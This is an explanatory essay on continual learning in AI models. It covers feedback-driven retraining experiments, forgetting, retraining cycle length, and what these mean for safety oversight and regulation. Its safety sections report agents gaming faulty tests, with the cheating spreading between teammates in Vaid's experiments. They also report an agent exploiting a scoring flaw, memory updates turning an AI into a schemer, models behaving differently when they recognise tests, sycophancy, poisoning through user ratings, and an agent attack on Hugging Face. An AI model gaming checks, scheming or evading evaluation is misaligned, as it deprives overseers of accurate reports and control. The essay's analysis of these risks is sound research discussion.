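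The second version of the sense had a different weakness, which was that it could score a polite reaction highly even when the model had failed. In one case, the user wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The sense gave this reaction full marks, so the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of the five lives that used this version learned from one to three such failures on their first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day, and never recovered.

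Kongsilp's third version first checks whether the user has clearly judged the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the oracle's 63, but the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up.

But the four survivors fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the oracle's models. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier lives had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting an oracle to two lessons a day.

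Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces little except failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence, because all the models began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 lives with a sense as judge learned from a failure that night, and six of them ended with 3 points or fewer. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28 points, and it had never accepted a lesson.

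#### When the user can't see the result

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customers see the conversation but not the database, so they often thank the model for work it hasn't done. The sense correctly detected their gratitude, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two models, with 1.7 billion weights, fell from 23% to 4%.

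A short formula shows why so many failures get in. Let *q* be the model's success rate, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a success, and *b* the chance that it accepts a failure. Then

share of failures among lessons = (1 − q)b / [(1 − q)b + qa]

For retail orders, before any training, the sense accepted about 50% of successes and only 6% of failures. At those rates, failures would still make up about half of the lessons for a model that succeeds 11% of the time, because it fails so often, but only about 1% for a model that succeeds 90% of the time. A stronger model can therefore learn safely from reactions that would harm a weaker one, but this depends on the user being able to judge the work. For airline bookings, the sense accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so even a model that succeeds 90% of the time would get more than a third of its lessons from failures. All these rates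 are rough because they come from a few dozen accepted conversations.

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. Pooling lessons from many users protects a fleet from the accident that destroyed the shopping models, because one polite give-up is harmless among thousands of other lessons. It doesn't help when most users make the same mistake, as the airline customers did, because more users would supply more lessons with the same share of failures.

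On τ²-bench, even correct lessons lowered the larger model's overall score, from 23% to 13% with the oracle as judge. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline bookings, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The tests were small, with only three lives of each kind. Still, a fleet that learns only from its successes could likewise get better at what it already does well and worse at other tasks.

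Kongsilp's results may not carry over to large models. The shopping model had little to learn beyond completing a purchase. It bought something on 19% of test requests before training and on 99% after two weeks of training with the oracle, but its choice of products didn't improve. A collapsed model had mostly stopped buying. A leading model can already complete a purchase, is better at evaluating its own work, and would train on far more than a few attempts a night.

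### Forgetting in larger models

The experiments on forgetting include somewhat larger models, but most of these experiments don't use records from real users. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights to answer science questions. The larger models began with better general skills, but models of every size had to lose a substantial part of their earlier skills to become very accurate at the new task. Some earlier studies found less forgetting in larger models, while one listed in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found more.

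The training method seems to matter more than the model's size. *RL's Razor* used supervised training, in which the model imitates fixed examples. Models forget less when they train on their own current behaviour, because each update then changes that behaviour less. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, with no special protection against forgetting.

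Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, found the same difference in a cycle much like a fleet's. Their models played simple puzzle games without being told the rules, wrote down what they learned, trained on it by self-distillation, and then played again. The models improved from round to round, and the smallest model kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions. A version trained to imitate the answers of a copy that could read the notes lost some of that ability.

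Writing the lessons down before training made a large difference. On one of the games, a model with 4 billion weights won 7.5% of the time before training, 7.8% after training on raw records of play, and 21.4% after training on written lessons. The lessons also worked best for the model that had written them. On another game, the smallest model reached 31% with its own lessons but 23% with a larger model's.

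*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to tokens that never appear in the new training text. Each training step makes these tokens slightly less likely, and Adam, the standard method for setting the size of each update, enlarges these small but persistent changes into full-sized updates. Modifying Adam removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights, without slowing the new learning. Repairing the damage afterwards recovered less than 5%, so developers have to prevent it during training.

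The usual protection against forgetting is to mix old material into the new training data, but the amount of old material grows with every cycle. In *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training*, Pakdamansavoji, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compress it into a few artificial examples that have nearly the same effect on the weights. They have tested this only on classifying short texts with a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

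### Pooling the lessons of 10,000 programmers

The best published evidence on pooling comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the work of more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent's cloud division. Cursor's Tab learns from whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Echo instead trains the model on the code the programmer ends up leaving in that place, so the model learns the right answer as well as the fact that its suggestion was wrong.

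Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Tab raised this figure largely by making fewer suggestions, but the share of all code that the model wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

Programmers outside the company, whose work had not contributed to the model's training, then used it. Their acceptance rate was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model, and it improved in every major programming language. This is direct evidence for the fast reading's assumption that pooled lessons help even firms that supplied no data. However, code completion is a favourable case because programmers everywhere use the same languages and many of the same tools.

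The gain came more from choosing good examples than from having many of them. Users made about 2.7 million requests a day, but the main training set held 50,000 examples, equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Tencent's team spent the five months improving the software that extracted, trimmed, checked and balanced the examples. In a separate test on Python code, however, results improved somewhat unevenly as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, and they showed no sign of levelling off.

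### What the experiments imply about cycle length

None of these experiments varied only the length of the retraining cycle. Kongsilp came closest with a variant that trained the model only after it had collected five new lessons and gave each lesson equal weight. Two of the five lives still collapsed, down from three. Waiting made each update larger but did not remove the polite give-ups from it.

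Fast updates were valuable when the lessons were sound. The shopping model with the oracle as its judge rose from 13 to 62 within a week, but it would have stayed at 13 for three months if it had trained once a quarter. Fast updates also gave models that learned unsound lessons more chances to get worse before anyone noticed. The self-judging models peaked after about six nights, so a developer who tested every checkpoint on tasks with known answers could have stopped there and kept the best one.

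A longer cycle also gives the developer time to learn whether attempts that users accepted actually worked. A customer who thanks the model for cancelling a flight will find out within weeks if the airline still charges for it, and Kongsilp proposes learning from later events such as returned goods and cancelled bookings. Suppose 80 of 100 accepted attempts are failures, and complaints over the next month expose 72 of them. If the developer discards those, 8 of the remaining 28 attempts are failures, or 29%. That would still be too many for a small model, but it is far better than 80%.

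The extra time is useful only if the developer uses it to check users' feedback. If nobody checks whether the work was good, a user's thanks are no more reliable after three months than after five hours. The right cycle length depends on how long it takes to find out, which is minutes for code that must run and up to a year for an error that surfaces in the annual accounts.

The central claim of the fast reading is that a leading model improves round after round from the varied work of millions of users. No experiment here combines these conditions. Tencent's experiment had thousands of real users, but only one task and a model of only 6.7 billion weights. Kongsilp made hundreds of successive updates, but each model had one simulated user. Kleine Buening and colleagues used real conversations on many topics, but trained each model on them only once.

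The experiments also do not show how much a fleet gains from its size. The Python test covered less than a sevenfold range of data, while Patel's doubt about the millionth consultant concerns a thousandfold range. None of the studies tested whether a model that had learned several jobs from its users needed fewer examples to learn the next one. They also did not compare the progress of people and models on the same unfamiliar job over the same months.

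## What the length of the cycle means for how dangerous AI is

Skeptics have long argued that models that learn poorly can't be very dangerous. In 2024, researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt found that language models could not learn new skills independently. The University of Bath's own account, which SciTechDaily published as *New Research Debunks AI Doomsday Myths* (2024), concluded that such models pose no existential threat. A 2025 essay, *These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control*, bases a similar conclusion on the retraining cycle:

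1. People are much more likely to lose control of an AI that can improve itself.
2. An agent may be able to rewrite the software around its model, but a better model needs a new training run, which takes weeks to months and a great deal of computing power.
3. An AI is unlikely to get these resources without people's agreement.

Conclusion: AI will improve slowly, with people involved, and a loss of control becomes much less likely.

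The essay applies this only to agents built on today's kind of language model and attributes a large part of the remaining danger to other designs. It also assumes that language models will reach a ceiling at about the level of a clever person. That looks doubtful, since *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes a year of striking advances in fields from mathematics to coding. The essay's second premise, that retraining takes months, is sound for today's largest models. But Forethought estimates that retraining would lengthen an AI-driven acceleration by only about 20%, which suggests that slow retraining gives us less time than the essay supposes.

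### What frozen weights protect against

A developer that freezes the weights can release exactly the model it tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage". Safety training and testing come after the other training, and no user can later undo them by changing the weights.

A copy with frozen weights also can't build lasting skill from its own failures. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through a company's security at each attempt. If it learns nothing, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If each failure multiplied its chance by 1.05, it would have a 93% chance. But a large fleet can make up for not learning by making more attempts. A thousand copies that learn nothing and make 100 attempts each would get through about 100 times on average.

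Lasting memory might also change what an AI tries to do. Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how updates to long-term memory could turn an AI that is well behaved at release into a consistent schemer, one that secretly works against its developers. A reader replying to Mallen expects the selection of text memories during use to be milder than reinforcement learning, so harmful aims that did not emerge in training would be unlikely to emerge later. The reader adds that this is less reassuring if the developer worked hard against scheming in training and did nothing about it afterwards.

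Slow cycles also give institutions time to respond. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Leading developers currently release one or two new versions in that time, but with a five-hour cycle they would release about 440.

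The extra months help only if people use them, and only against dangers that would first appear in the next version. Anthropic warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient, and that agents could begin to interact more with each other than with people before anyone understands how to make this go well.

### Harm from what a model already knows

In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the safety organisation Redwood Research. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accepts that the attack was harmful and blames OpenAI for giving its agents dangerous features, removing restrictions and containing them badly. If he is right, the danger came mainly from what the company allowed the agents to do, which a slower retraining cycle would not have changed.

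Shared weights also make a fleet's failures more alike, as happened when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. If two reviewers each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of dangerous actions get past both, but if the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, the full 5% do. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour that arises during a session may appear in many copies at once, and that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone.

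#### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from their teammates. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents, all running released models with fixed weights.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. Its instructions were to report a task it couldn't complete, and not to get around the tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

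Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submitted code. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked well if the record did not show that the cheat had been accepted. With one cheater in such a record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

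Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. But cheating can also start without being planted. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent discovered a flaw in the scoring system and a way to exploit it, which spread through a shared library and later through messages. Other agents objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the channel DeepMind had given them for complaints.

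Cheating spread in Vaid's experiments even though the agents' weights were fixed, but the fixed weights may have limited how long it lasted. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. Vaid considers it an open question whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would do lasting damage.

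### Test results with a half-life

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) examines what would happen if a model's weights changed during use. When a government institute tests a model today, the weights are fixed, so the institute's report remains valid until the next release. If the model kept learning, the report would have a "half-life", because each update could make it less accurate.

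A simple calculation shows how this depends on the cycle. Let *p* be the chance that one update makes a report seriously wrong. After *n* updates, the chance that the report still holds is

(1 − p)^n

If each update has a 1% chance of invalidating a report on the model, the chance that the report still holds falls to one half after 69 updates. That takes 13 years at one update every ten weeks, but two weeks at one every five hours. This comparison overstates the risk of short cycles, because five hours of training normally changes a model much less than a major release does. Ten weeks contain 336 five-hour cycles, so if each small update carried 1/336 of the risk of a large one, the report would last about equally long on either schedule. Short cycles therefore invalidate a report sooner only if many small updates together are riskier than one large update with the same amount of learning.

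They could well be, because live records are harder to curate than a training set that staff have had months to prepare. The Oxford initiative describes three ways in which a coding assistant could drift without anyone intending it:

- It learns from security researchers who discuss software flaws for good reasons, and becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to refuse less.
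- It learns to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and behaves more cautiously when it meets them.

Safety training does not reliably prevent this, because its effects are stored in weights that also change when the model learns other things. Someone can delete a harmful saved note, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights.

Responsibility would be harder to assign too. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model doesn't discriminate by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't detect it, while the developer had the expertise but no longer controlled what the model learned.

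### Patel's eight predictions

Patel expects continual learning to change how companies compete and how governments oversee them. In his August 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a base model that updates daily from millions of sessions.

His first prediction concerns regulation. Many proposals rely on a check between training and deployment, but if a model trains while people use it, there is no gap between the two. Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections, and he thinks it unwise to lock in a system of safety rules now. Singer and colleagues accept that early rules may be ineffective, but point out that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies.

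That law already requires more than a single check. Besides the quarterly summaries, developers must publish a report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The EU's code of practice similarly calls for risk management before a significant update, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Frequent small updates could fall below such thresholds. Suppose each five-hour update lowers a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by 0.05 percentage points. No single update is substantial, but after 440 of them the rate has fallen by 22 points. A regulator could detect this by comparing each version with the last one that was fully tested. Monthly inspections could also miss changes, since they would examine only about one version in 146 for a fleet on a five-hour cycle.

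Patel also predicts that developers will have to rethink alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, because most current techniques are designed for models with frozen weights. He asks how developers would stop users from planting hidden malicious behaviour in a model that pools everyone's lessons. The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis*, where one user planted false claims through ratings, show that the concern is realistic for small models. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that an attacker could supply harmful examples one at a time, which would be harder to detect than submitting a whole dataset at once.

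He also expects pressure to deploy early. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, that delay would mean losing four months of learning, and a competitor with a worse model could catch up by releasing first. So far, developers can still wait. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August the company had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it planned to keep for internal use. But this doesn't refute the prediction, which is about a time when models improve mainly through use.

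Three more predictions are about competition. The best model would attract the hardest work and learn the most from it, so leading companies would pull further ahead. Customers would find it hard to change supplier, because that would be like dismissing an employee who has spent months learning how the organisation works. Developers might then offer discounts to businesses that allow training on their sessions, or withhold the best models from those that refuse. Many businesses now keep their data out of training. If they gave in, the fleet would learn faster, but more unchecked material would also reach the weights.

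Patel's other two predictions affect how many different models inspectors would have to check. By his count, there are now fewer than five prominent AI "minds", and they are very similar. Different experience would make them diverge, which should reduce the danger of shared errors but would give inspectors more to test. Wilf-Townsend expects at least as many models as users if each person's use changes their own model. Patel's calculation suggests fewer. A set of weights is cheap to run only when it handles thousands of requests at once, so an individual with a fully separate model might pay 100 times as much for computing. Large organisations could afford their own versions, but most individuals would continue to share one unless small adapters were enough to give each person their own version.

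### Can a developer test every checkpoint?

The most direct way to address these worries is to test each version before anyone uses it, as Cursor does with automatic checks in every five-hour cycle. Users still get a fixed model that has passed some tests, which is the main benefit of frozen weights. But a full safety evaluation can involve weeks of expert work, and automatic checks can detect only the faults that someone thought to test for.

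Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. If the tests fail 5% of sound checkpoints, a developer on a five-hour cycle would get about 22 false alarms a quarter. Loosening the tests would reduce these but let more real faults through. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a system that rejects every update will have a perfect safety record while the model learns nothing. It therefore recommends counting the useful updates that a test blocks as well as the harmful ones it admits.

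The choice of measurement can also reverse the result. *ContinualDrive* (2026) simulated updates to software that plans a car's movements. An update could seem to help or harm the software depending on which earlier version it was compared with and whether the test let the software's decisions affect what happened next.

A model that is tested repeatedly may also learn to pass the tests. The Oxford initiative warns that continuous evaluation would become part of what the model learns from. In *CoLLAS 2025 keynote*, Chan (2025) lists cheap, fast tests that avoid this problem among the field's open challenges.

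A developer could instead limit what an update may change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) shows how to calculate a region of possible weights within which a model is certain to keep a chosen level of performance on a task. If training moves the weights outside the region, the method moves them back to its edge. With several tasks, the weights must stay where all the regions overlap. The developer can then update the model without repeating every test. However, the guarantee covers only the properties the developer chose to certify, and each added property can reduce the room for new learning.

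The Oxford initiative suggests checking the model's internal mechanisms too. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse dangerous requests, they could check those features after every update and might detect a change before it showed in the model's behaviour. Current methods for mapping such features assume that the model stays the same, so this would need new tools.

Companies could also delay releases until testing is done. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says it is plausible that companies will keep their fastest-changing models mostly internal and release snapshots as often as they can evaluate them thoroughly. This assumes that neither open-source competitors nor regulators push them to do otherwise, and the essay leaves open how likely it is. Outsiders would then use fixed versions, but the company's own staff would work with a less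 tested model, which is one reason SB 53's reports on internal use matter.

Short cycles would also have safety benefits. A developer that found a new kind of misbehaviour could retrain the model within hours instead of adding a line to its instructions and waiting for the next release. But the ability to change the weights quickly also allows the model to drift quickly, so the benefit depends on whether developers detect faults faster than the model picks them up.

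### What ten researchers expect

A survey published on the forum LessWrong in 2026 asked AI safety researchers about continual learning. Ten people responded, including staff of METR and Redwood Research and several who asked to remain anonymous. One did not want their answers published, and the other nine could skip any question.

The survey had 18 questions with numerical answers, and respondents all fell on the same side of the midpoint on only three. On one of these, all expected continual learning to give people more opportunities to corrupt a model through training. Five of seven thought there was a less than 50% chance that continually learning agents would be widespread within three years. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to transform the economy would be such an agent. Eight of nine expected these agents to reflect on their own goals, but only three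 of seven expected this to change the goals of early transformative agents significantly.

So few answers can't show what the field believes. Even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with anything from about 36% to 92% of all researchers, and nine out of nine would be compatible with more than a quarter of researchers disagreeing. These respondents were not a random sample, and the essays they commented on changed substantially before publication.

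The written comments contain arguments that readers can judge for themselves. One respondent thought developers avoid continual learning because they can't know what users will write, and so can't control what the model becomes. Another suggested that AI companies may already be closer to continual learning than people imagine, because the agents they use internally share so much through common code and files of saved skills.
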